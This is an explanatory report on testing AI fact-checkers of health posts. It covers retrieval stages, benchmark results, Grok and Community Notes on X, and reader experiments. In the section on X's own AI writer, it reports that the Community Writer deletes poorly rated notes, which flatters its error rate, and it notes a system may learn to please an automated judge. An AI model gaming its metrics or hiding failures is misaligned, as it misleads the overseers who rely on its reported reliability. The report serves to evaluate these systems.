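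Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those above 30 billion typically accepted fewer than 25%. But Balloli and colleagues saw little improvement between Qwen models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, so a moderately larger model may not help. The models in both studies are well behind current ones, so an operator should rerun the test on the exact version it plans to use.

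A tester can pair each false claim with a true one on the same subject and present each claim in a forum post, in a discharge note and on its own. The classifier then judges all six texts. Comparing its verdicts across the three settings shows how the surrounding text affects them, and the true claims show whether a sceptical model can tell true from false or just rejects everything.

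## Testing systems that look up evidence

A retrieval system searches for evidence before it gives a verdict, so it can find guidance issued after the model's training and show its sources. But the search can fail in several ways, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which failure caused an error.

### Five stages, each with its own score

Take the claim that turmeric lowers cholesterol better than statins. The system first writes a query, such as "turmeric versus statins cholesterol trial". It searches a collection, which may be the web, a medical database or a set of finished fact-checks. A ranking program moves the most relevant documents to the top, an LLM reads the first few, and the system gives a verdict. A tester can score each stage:

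| Stage | Question for the tester | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Does the query keep the treatment, outcome and population? | Share of queries that do |
| Search | Do the first ten results include a document that settles the claim? | Hit rate at 10: share of claims for which they do |
| Ranking | How near the top is that document? | Average of 1/rank, so first place scores 1 and fourth place 0.25 |
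| Reading | Does the cited page support what the system says about it? | Share of cited statements with support |
| Verdict | Does the system choose the right label when it has good evidence? | Precision and recall for each label |

Some systems look for evidence but don't judge whether a claim is true. Stony Brook University's *Scrolling for the Truth* (2026) describes one that identifies posts making scientific health claims and looks for the research paper behind each post. It was about 90% accurate at the early stages but only 70% accurate at finding the paper. If errors in the early stages and in finding the paper were independent, the system would get both right for about 63% of posts.

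The tester should also check the verdict and its source together. Suppose a system judges 100 claims:

| | Cited source supports the verdict | Cited source doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Wrong verdict | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The system's ordinary accuracy is 80%, but only 56% of its answers are both correct and supported. The other 24 correct verdicts lack support, so the model may have remembered the answer or guessed. A reader who followed the citation would find no reason to believe the verdict, and the model could easily be wrong once the medical advice changes. In the five wrong verdicts with supporting sources, the system read the page correctly, but the page was outdated, mistaken or about different patients.

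### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's verdicts

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured how much better LLMs check political claims when they have evidence. They tested 15 LLMs from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, using versions from 2024 and early 2025. Each model judged 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked, using PolitiFact's six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire", which means false and ridiculous. The models could also answer "not enough information".

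The researchers tested the models without evidence, with built-in web search if they had it, and with summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | No evidence | Web search | Six curated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.91 |
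| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | Not tested | 0.38 |

Without evidence, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Three of the four reasoning models scored higher than their standard versions, but only by 0.06 on average, and the fourth scored slightly lower. Web search helped the GPT models a lot, but the Gemini models did worse with it and almost never cited a page.

Curated summaries raised macro-F1 by a relative average of 233%. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 0.26 to 0.90, a 241% increase. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes the average as an improvement in accuracy, but it refers to macro-F1.

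Each curated summary also ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims the six summaries returned by the search included the one for that claim's own fact-check. Most models therefore only had to recognise the matching summary and copy its label. This is good evidence that an LLM can reuse a finished fact-check, but weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that LLMs are limited by access to information, not by reasoning. A harder test would remove the verdicts from the summaries, or each claim's own fact-check from the database.

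Web search may have helped by finding existing fact-checks, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the original PolitiFact article, but a new health rumour would not have such an article. When the database search missed the right summary, the models were poor at recognising that they should answer "not enough information".

### Why six labels give lower scores than two

GPT-4o's macro-F1 of 0.26 is for six labels, so it doesn't mean that the model would get three-quarters of true-or-false questions wrong. Random guessing is right about 17% of the time with six equally likely labels and 50% with two. Small disagreements also count as errors when there are six labels. Suppose a model judges 100 claims and chooses PolitiFact's exact label for 30, a different label on the same side of the scale for 50, and a label on the wrong side for 20. It is 30% accurate on six labels and 80%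 accurate on two. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims with two labels, but between 10% and 47% accurate on individual labels with all six.

Macro-F1 can't be compared with accuracy either. On this test set, a program that always answered "false" would have an accuracy of 31%, higher than GPT-4o's 27% without evidence, but a macro-F1 of only 0.08.

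The study's best result, a macro-F1 of 0.92, came from GPT-4o with both web search and curated summaries. Of its roughly 490 errors, about 300 were "pants on fire" claims that it gave another label, probably "false" in most cases. Those "false" labels would be correct on a scale with only true and false, so the error count depends heavily on the rating scale.

### When the collection doesn't hold the answer

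In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026), published in August, Deka and Singh gave models evidence retrieved from PubMed. They combined claims from PUBHEALTH, SciFact, HealthVer, HealthFC and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. Their system turned each of 1,752 test claims into a PubMed query, and they saved the results so that every model would see the same documents.

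The search returned something for 87% of claims. Where the researchers knew which paper a claim came from, that paper was among the first ten results only 22% of the time. They then compared average macro-F1 with no evidence, with the PubMed results and with the datasets' own reference evidence:

| Evidence supplied | LLMs asked only for a label | Biomedical classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.331 | 0.547 |
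| PubMed results | 0.343 | 0.386 |
| Reference evidence | 0.648 | 0.692 |

The models were able to use good evidence, but the search rarely found it, and the PubMed results made the classifiers perform much worse. The verdict stage has problems too, since scores stayed below 0.7 even with reference evidence. Those scores might have been lower still on unfamiliar material, because the reference evidence for 588 test claims also appeared elsewhere in the dataset.

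To measure how much of the possible benefit a search delivers, Deka and Singh look at the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label:

benefit recovered = (probability with retrieved evidence − probability with none) / (probability with reference evidence − probability with none)

If the probability is 0.40 without evidence, 0.50 with retrieved evidence and 0.80 with reference evidence, the search recovers 0.10 / 0.40 = 25% of the benefit of reference evidence. The overall score limits each value to between −1 and 1, then averages over the claims for which reference evidence helps. It was 0.68 on PubMedQA but −0.38 on PUBHEALTH, where retrieved evidence usually lowered the probability.

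PubMed is a suitable evidence source for PubMedQA because the questions come from research abstracts. PUBHEALTH includes news stories and rumours that an abstract often can't settle, though a guideline or an official statement might. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A search agent trained on SciFact improved results less on HealthFC's general health claims than on SciFact.

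The choice of collection matters even more for local rumours. In April 2024, a video claimed that an outbreak of haemorrhagic fever had killed a student in Kogi State, Nigeria. The state government settled the claim by announcing that the patient had tested negative and that there was no outbreak, which a general fact sheet on Lassa fever couldn't have shown.

Bukar, Abduljalil and colleagues (2026) describe the Kogi case in *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification*. They planned to combine World Health Organization fact sheets with Nigerian outbreak reports, but the system they tested searched only a fallback collection of five sentences, each about a different disease. It returned three sentences for every claim, so at least two were about the wrong disease.

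The researchers used 42 of their 67 claims to train the models and 14 to test them. DeBERTa got 5 of the 14 right both with and without retrieval. They attribute the lack of improvement to the small, generic collection of documents, which surely contributed. But DeBERTa gave every test claim the same label both times, so its output didn't depend on the claim or the evidence, and better documents might not have helped. The best model, BERT without retrieval, got 10 right, with a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 45% to 88%. The study is a useful warning about small collections, but it can't show whether retrieval works for Nigerian health claims.

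Retrieval looks more useful when the documents cover the claims. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) tests a small system that checks spoken claims against legal or medical texts and can answer "not covered". On 141 legal claims, retrieval cut serious errors from 20 to 5. The system was 87.8% accurate on 148 claims about allergies, though the researchers wrote the test claims themselves, and real posts are probably messier.

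### Finding a page without reading it

A model may not open the right page even when its search returns it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training, including 62 changes to US drug labels. When GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three GPT-5.6 models, used its own web search, it answered from the short previews in the search results 54% of the time, without opening a page.

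The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same search results. Answers were outdated in 87 of 1,366 cases (6.4%) when the model opened no page, compared with 8 of 632 (1.3%) when it cited a page it had opened. Some of the weaker models also opened fewer pages, which may explain part of the gap. A second experiment gives better evidence that reading the page matters. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page in the search results, but none when the researchers put the same page in its prompt.

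Many of the worst failures involved sports facts, so these rates don't apply to health posts. Drug labels may be harder in another way, because the model has to interpret a long medical document after opening it. Testers should log which pages a system opens, since its citations don't show what it read.

### One claim, three trials

Medical evidence often conflicts. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, cites a study of 1,567 treatments and other interventions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the research on a medical question. Only about one in ten had high-certainty evidence for its main outcome.

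Suppose a post says, "Vitamin D cuts every adult's risk of a fracture by a third." The search returns three trials, all invented for this example:

| Trial | Participants | Treatment | Fractures with treatment | Fractures with placebo | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-home trial | Residents with an average age of 84 | Vitamin D and calcium | 120 of 1,500 | 180 of 1,500 | −33% |
| Large trial | Healthy adults aged 50 to 70 | Vitamin D | 296 of 10,000 | 304 of 10,000 | −3% |
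| Small trial | Healthy adults aged 50 to 70 | Vitamin D | 3 of 200 | 5 of 200 | −40% |

A system that counts studies would answer "supported", because two of the three report a reduction of at least a third. Combining the groups gives 419 fractures with treatment and 489 with placebo, a 14% reduction that doesn't match the effect in either care-home residents or healthy adults.

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a benchmark of questions with conflicting sources, has better rules in its prompts. The model must choose evidence that fits the population or condition in the question, must not credit one ingredient with the effect of a mixture, and must not confuse a finding of no effect with a lack of evidence.

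Under those rules, the care-home trial can't support the post, because it tested a combination in much older people. The small trial is inconclusive, because its 95% confidence interval runs from an 85% reduction in risk to a 148% increase. The large trial's interval runs from a 17% reduction to a 14% increase. This rules out a reduction of a third in healthy adults aged 50 to 70, and so refutes the claim about "every adult".

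If a system correctly answers "refuted" but cites the small trial, the tester should count that as a failure. The trial is the wrong source, even though it covers the right treatment and population.

The same trials can also test whether the system accounts for the population a claim describes. If the post instead says that vitamin D with calcium cuts fractures in care-home residents by a third, the care-home trial supports it, so the system should not give both posts the same verdict. The tester can then remove the large trial and run the original post again. The correct verdict is now "not enough information", because neither remaining trial can settle the original claim.

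### Scoring a written note

Some systems write explanations for readers, which a true-or-false score can't assess. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-HealthCN, a dataset for testing notes on health posts. It contains 1,200 posts that X users had flagged, split equally between text, images and video. Each post has a human-written Community Note, and X's raters had found half of these notes helpful and half unhelpful.

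A note fails if it is longer than 280 characters. GPT-4.1 then asks whether its evidence is relevant, whether it represents that evidence correctly and whether its style is helpful. A note has to pass each check before it reaches the next, so a correct conclusion with an irrelevant source fails. The table gives the share of all notes still passing at each check, averaged over the three kinds of post:

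| Author of the notes | Relevant evidence | Evidence represented correctly | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on X | 75% | 54% | 38% |
| Grok-4.3 with web search | 93% | 76% | 69% |
| EvoNote | 97% | 89% | 81% |

EvoNote, the researchers' own system, runs on MedGemma-27B, searches the web and stores lessons from its earlier notes. Grok-4.3's notes fail most often at the second check, so its main weakness here is misrepresenting evidence. Counting relevant sources would not reveal this problem.

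If two notes have the same overall result, GPT-4.1 compares how understandable, meaningful, usable and trustworthy they are. EvoNote's notes won 89.6% of comparisons with the human notes, counting a tie as half a win. Many of those human notes were poor, but EvoNote's notes were still preferred 74% of the time against the 460 that had passed every check.

In a blind evaluation, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of human judges on 91% of overall preferences. That is reassuring, but EvoNote also learns from automated feedback on the same four qualities, so it may be especially good at satisfying an automated judge. MM-HealthCN doesn't test whether raters on X would find EvoNote's notes helpful. Users had already flagged every post in the benchmark, so it can't measure how often a system would write a misleading "correction" of an accurate post. It also doesn't test whether systems can interpret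 images and video, because they worked from written captions.

### What is known about the newest models

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of how well models released in late 2026 judge the truth of health posts. The PolitiFact scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they can't be used to estimate what current models can do. *KlinikeBench* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 but tests them on clinical cases.

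The closest recent evidence comes from a study of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. Gemini generates the overviews, but the researchers don't name the version. They used one program to check whether the cited pages supported the statements, and GPT-4.1 to grade the answers against criteria written by physicians.

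After correction for the checking program's errors, cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the statements that could be checked (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). One overview included an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages included it. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, so the 54% score doesn't mean that nearly half the statements were false. But where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of overviews included one.

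Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate (correlation 0.01), and those without citations scored about as well as the rest. Errors in the automated measures could have hidden a weak relationship, but the result is still a good reason to score citations and accuracy separately.

Newer models don't always stay closer to their sources than older ones. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from 22 October 2026 that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. The rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%, with Gemini 4 Argon at 12.1%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. The leaderboard tests general summarising, so it doesn't show that newer models are worse at judging health claims, but operators shouldn't assume that an upgraded model will read evidence more accurately.

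A live system can also change between tests. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Some answers were inconsistent, and some presented outdated information as current. Operators should run the same health claims on several days, save the documents the system retrieves each time, and repeat the test whenever the model or its search tool changes.

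## Measuring AI verdicts shown to the public

After launch, users rather than the operator choose the posts, and anyone, not only testers, may read the verdicts. Testers then also have to measure how often the verdicts are right on the posts people actually ask about and how the verdicts change what readers believe.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

A user of X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer, usually in about a minute. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

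The researchers compared the bots' ratings of 100 sampled posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its programming interface (API) agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, at a rate not significantly different from that among the fact-checkers themselves.

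Guessing would probably score below 50%, because the ratings included options between true and false, so an agreement rate of 54.5% is probably further above chance than it looks. A bot can also match or exceed the rate at which fact-checkers agree with each other without being as reliable as a fact-checker. If three fact-checkers rate a post "false", "false" and "misleading", only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), but a bot that answers "false" agrees with two of the three people (67%).

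Opposite verdicts are more informative. Of the posts that both bots rated, 13.6% were rated true by one and false by the other. If each of these had a right answer, one bot was wrong each time, so the bots' average rate of outright errors across all the posts they both rated was at least 6.8%.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a larger, September 2026 version of the Renault study, with 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. If the Grok-3 figure is for the public bot's replies, the gap has nearly closed, but if it is for the model reached through the API, it repeats the earlier finding. With 188 posts, the figures are uncertain by several percentage points.

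The API result illustrates the risk of testing a different product from the one the public uses. The public bot may use different instructions or a lighter model, and it has to answer at once. When researchers put the same post to the API months later, a search may also return fact-checks that didn't exist when the user asked, which would be the same hindsight problem that Lu and Setiawan measured. Testers can avoid that problem by scoring the replies that users received.

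Chatbots can get a claim wrong even after a fact-check of it has been published. In August 2026, Full Fact reported that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after the charity had written about them. The news feature *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* cites another comparison, in which Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of those ratings may be correct, because a note can object to missing context in a post whose central claim is true.

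### Few health posts and no health score

No one seems to have published a figure for these bots' accuracy on health posts alone. A general sample can't supply one because it contains too few health posts. Wack and Warren collected a random 10% of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". The requests in their final sample concerned 29,294 posts, and a keyword program classed 723 of those posts (2.5%) as health and medicine. At that rate, a random sample of 188 posts would contain about five health posts. The real share is probably higher, because the program couldn't assign a topic to 12,106 posts. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, used an LLM to label 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and put health at 8.7%, but those exchanges include requests for information, jokes and debates as well as fact-checks.

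| | Health posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that users asked Grok to verify | 723 | 29,294 |
| Judged true, of those Grok called true or false | 49.6% | 51.4% |
| At least one Community Note written | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| Note displayed to readers | 4.7% | 3.3% |

The second row records only Grok's own verdicts, so it doesn't measure accuracy. As a check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. When Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is weak evidence that either chatbot is right, because both can make the same mistake.

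The row does suggest that about half of the posts people ask about are accurate. Posts that users send to a chatbot are therefore much closer to a balanced test set than posts in a moderation queue, and the same classifier would have higher precision on them. Testers should also check "true" verdicts as carefully as "false" ones, since someone who asks whether a cancer remedy works may act on a wrong "true".

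Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link that the user could check. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. Bobek and colleagues found that the replies typically reached small audiences, so a wrong reply may mislead only the person who asked, unless someone shares it. A tester should therefore record how many views each reply gets as well as its verdict.

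### What a "helpful" note means

Community Notes doesn't ask raters whether a post is true. They rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's algorithm looks for approval from people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it explains each rating as:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If left-leaning raters all like a note and right-leaning raters all dislike it, the last term can explain the ratings, so the note's helpfulness stays low. If both groups like it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so helpfulness rises. X displays the note once its helpfulness passes a threshold. It gives other notes the status "not helpful" or, most often, "needs more ratings".

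A displayed note may add context without disputing the post's main claim, so it isn't equivalent to a "false" verdict. When Wack and Warren classified displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, 37% were about framing, context, outdated information or minor details. A correct note can also stay hidden because few people rated it, or because raters thought the post didn't need one.

Under its rules, X never displays a Community Note that says a post is accurate, so the program can't reassure readers that a vaccine post is sound, only warn them that one is misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes calling a post accurate in Wack and Warren's sample, 27% of all the notes on the sampled posts. Raters marked these notes helpful in 61% of ratings, compared with 50% for notes calling a post misleading.

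Notes that win approval across political lines can also be medically accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. That study came out before AI writers joined the system, and it doesn't measure how many misleading posts went without a note. The paper also cites research in which 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one.

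### A field test of AI-written notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence on posts that users had flagged. GPT-5-mini then decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. The system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters could see which notes came from AI.

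X rated 13.1% of the AI notes helpful and 1.1% not helpful, compared with 18.0% and 4.1% of the human notes. The remaining 86% of AI notes and 78% of human notes reached neither status, so the 13.1% helpful rate doesn't mean that the other 87% of AI notes were wrong.

The AI writer started at a disadvantage. X let it see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and X's algorithm pulls a note's helpfulness towards zero when it has few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore made several fairer comparisons, including these two:

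| Notes compared | AI: helpful | Human: helpful | AI: not helpful | Human: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes (1,614 AI, 1,332 human) | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Written within an hour of each other on the same post (190 AI, 215 human) | 21.6% | 22.8% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| At least 30 ratings (680 AI, 858 human) | 27.9% | 27.0% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

In the last two rows, the difference in helpful notes is small enough to be due to chance, but the AI notes are still less likely to end up as "not helpful". When the researchers recalculated helpfulness using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

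Some comparisons favoured the AI writer, but when Li and Bakker paired AI and human notes on the same post and gave each post equal weight, the AI note scored higher 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 43% to 50%). The experiment is good evidence that AI notes can earn approval about as often as human ones, but not that they are generally better.

Raters favoured the AI notes most on health topics. Among politically moderate raters, the estimated advantage was 0.17 (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.27) on a scale where "not helpful" counts as 0 and "helpful" as 1. On posts with both kinds of note, the estimate fell to 0.12 (interval −0.02 to 0.26), so part of the advantage may come from differences between the posts. No medical expert checked the notes in this test, so the result doesn't establish that they were medically accurate.

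Raters who found fault with a note could choose a reason, and they chose "note not needed" more often for AI notes (37%) than for human ones (26%). Li and Bakker say this often happened when the writer took jokes, satire or opinions literally. A test suite of paired posts tests for the same weakness.

The AI writer could also abstain, and the posts it skipped offer a rough check on what it missed. It decided that 29% of the posts it received needed no note. Contributors later wrote notes on 39% of those posts, and X displayed a human note on about 8% of them. X also displayed a human note on 12% of the posts the AI skipped for lack of evidence. Testers should first read the skipped posts that later displayed a human note, although a displayed note doesn't prove that the skip was a mistake.

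### X's own AI writer

AI writers now produce a large share of the notes that readers see. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an AI system run by X's team. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be rated helpful as everyone else's.

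The comparison favors the Community Writer because it chooses which posts to write about. One model predicts which posts will get a helpful note and discards 83% of the candidates in the largest feed. Other models then reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. A human who writes about an obscure but dangerous remedy may receive fewer helpful ratings for more useful work. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for differences between the feeds that AI writers use.

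The Community Writer also deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. If a writer submits 100 notes, 10 of which would be rated "not helpful", and deletes 8 of those 10 in time, its "not helpful" rate falls from 10% to 2%, although it wrote the same notes. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted notes together with those rated "not helpful". Anyone comparing AI writers should do the same, because otherwise the writer that deletes most aggressively will look the most reliable.

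At almost every stage, the system learns from what raters approved in the past. That should make its notes clear and neutral, but it doesn't guarantee that they are medically accurate, because most raters can't judge a drug trial. The paper reports ratings, views and speed, but no expert check of whether the Community Writer's notes are true. An operator could have clinicians check random samples of displayed, undisplayed and deleted health notes.

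Speed may be the strongest argument for automation. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. *Needs More Ratings* cites studies in which notes appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened. Even an accurate note may therefore appear too late to reach more than a few of the people who saw the claim.

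Chatbots may also draw people away from checking posts themselves. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou on the three months after Grok arrived on X. Requests for Community Notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the trend of the previous three months. This evidence is only suggestive, because the baseline is short and other things could have changed at the same time. If Grok did reduce this activity, testing only its accuracy would miss that harm.

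### A wrong note on a genuine video

In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. A proposed Community Note wrongly dated the video to 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), X's system never approved the note, and only some users could see it. Screenshots spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on the claim in a post he later deleted. People publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation.

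Either a person or a program could have written the note, since X had admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. The rating stage worked, because the note was never displayed to the general public. But the note still misled people, and an error rate based only on displayed notes would leave it out. Operators who let anyone see draft verdicts should measure the accuracy of the drafts too.

Grok has no such stage, because its first answer is public. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking* repeats an Al Jazeera report that Grok wrongly said a trans pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash. That error was certainly automated, but Grok spread a false claim rather than rejecting a true one. The article attributes many such errors to breaking news, when a model has little reliable material to draw on. A new outbreak would pose the same problem for health verdicts.

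### Correct, wrong and unsure verdicts

Testers need an experiment to measure how verdicts affect readers, because people who ask for a fact-check may differ from those who don't. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 people in the United States the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, participants saw the headlines alone, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, with the option to see those fact-checks, or with fact-checks by people.

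The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 35% of the false ones has a discernment of 25 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points on average. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The average hides what happened with each kind of verdict. This table compares people who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks with people who saw none:

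| Headline and verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | No clear change | +11.1 points |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 points | No clear change |
| True, ChatGPT unsure | 13 | No clear change | No clear change |
| False, called false | 18 | No clear change | No clear change |
| False, ChatGPT unsure | 2 | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |

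ChatGPT recognised 18 of the 20 false headlines, and 18 of its 22 "false" verdicts were right, a precision of 82%. But those correct warnings had no detectable effect on belief, while the four wrong ones made people doubt true news. "Unsure" verdicts on false headlines made people more likely to believe them, perhaps because readers took "unsure" to mean the headline might be true. Only two headlines produced that result, so something particular to them could explain it.

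The human fact-checks worked mostly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and made little difference to belief in false ones. ChatGPT could hardly match this because it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines. The experiment doesn't show that people distrust AI, because the two sets of fact-checks differed in content and only participants who saw ChatGPT's were told who had written them.

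When participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who looked were much more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly called false. This doesn't show that the fact-checks caused the belief, because people may have looked up headlines that already seemed believable. DeVerna and colleagues allow for this by treating the comparison as non-causal.

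*PNAS* published the study in December 2024, but it used ChatGPT 3.5, which was already an old model and hedged far more than later ones. Renault and colleagues ran a newer experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. LLM fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in earlier studies. The most likely reason for the different result is that the newer fact-checks were more accurate and more definite, though the experiments also used different material.

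If readers do follow verdicts, the benefit depends heavily on how often the verdicts are right. Suppose a correct verdict moves belief 10 points in the right direction and a wrong one moves it 13 points in the wrong direction:

average change = share correct × 10 − share wrong × 13

Readers gain 7.7 points on average when 90% of verdicts are correct, but only 0.8 when 60% are. Testers can estimate the effects of correct and wrong verdicts by showing readers some of each, then weight those effects by the error rate in real use. Because a wrong verdict on a health post could put a participant at risk, testers should tell all participants at the end of the experiment which verdicts were wrong.

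### Whether readers discount a verdict from AI

People could ignore good verdicts because a machine produced them. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three online experiments in which they told 3,978 participants whether fact-checks were human work or AI-assisted. The fact-checks still helped participants tell true from false when participants knew that AI was involved. These experiments give more direct evidence about trust than the headline experiment because they were designed to test the effect of knowing about the AI.

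Li and Bakker's field test is consistent with this, since raters gave AI notes good ratings even though X had labeled them as AI-written. But those raters are volunteers who enjoy checking facts, and they may be more open to a well-sourced AI note than most readers are.

The name of the AI system can affect readers' response to a verdict more than the fact that an AI wrote it. In the Renault experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew Grok had written. Perplexity's fact-checks produced no such split. A test that hides the system's name could therefore overestimate how well a verdict works with some readers. For health posts, the operator should test the verdict exactly as it will appear, including the logo, and report the effect separately for groups who may distrust the source.

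Readers may prefer AI-written explanations when they don't know the source. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (2025), 99 people compared LLM-written and professional fact-checks of inaccurate health information. More than 60% of responses favoured the LLM's articles, although these expressed less certainty and used fewer persuasive strategies. Preference is a poor substitute for accuracy, because readers without medical training can't easily tell whether a clear explanation is correct. The study covered only inaccurate claims, so it can't show how readers would react to a fluent article that rejects sound advice.

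A good experiment separates who checked the post from how they checked it. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the fact-checker was human or AI, and whether it relied on evidence, on telltale features of fake news, or on an unexplained method. If readers rejected only the unexplained AI verdicts, adding reasons might solve the problem. *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) compared health with social topics and included fact-checks that people and AI had produced together. Its 480 participants were divided among 12 combinations, with about 40 in each. That is enough to compare human and AI sources overall, but not to detect modest differences that appear only for health topics.

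### Posts without a label

A visible verdict can also affect how readers judge posts without one. If readers see "false" on some posts, they may assume that the rest have passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. In their experiments, warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

How much readers should infer from a missing note depends on the system's recall. If Grok's verdicts are correct, 1,000 posts in the proportions that Wack and Warren found would include 486 false posts and 514 true ones. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the false posts and 1.6% of the true ones, or about 34 and 8 of these posts. Of the 958 posts without a note, 452 (47.2%) would be false. This is close to the 48.6% of all posts that are false, so the absence of a note should barely change a reader's mind about whether a post is true.

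A system that labelled 90% of the false posts and 2% of the true ones would leave 553 posts unlabelled, only about 9% of them false. Readers could reasonably take the lack of a label as evidence that a post is true. Relying on missing labels is riskiest when a system labels enough posts to look thorough but misses most of the false ones. It is also riskier on topics where recall is low. A reader who has learned to rely on labels for vaccine posts may trust an unlabelled nutrition post, even though the classifier performs poorly on nutrition.

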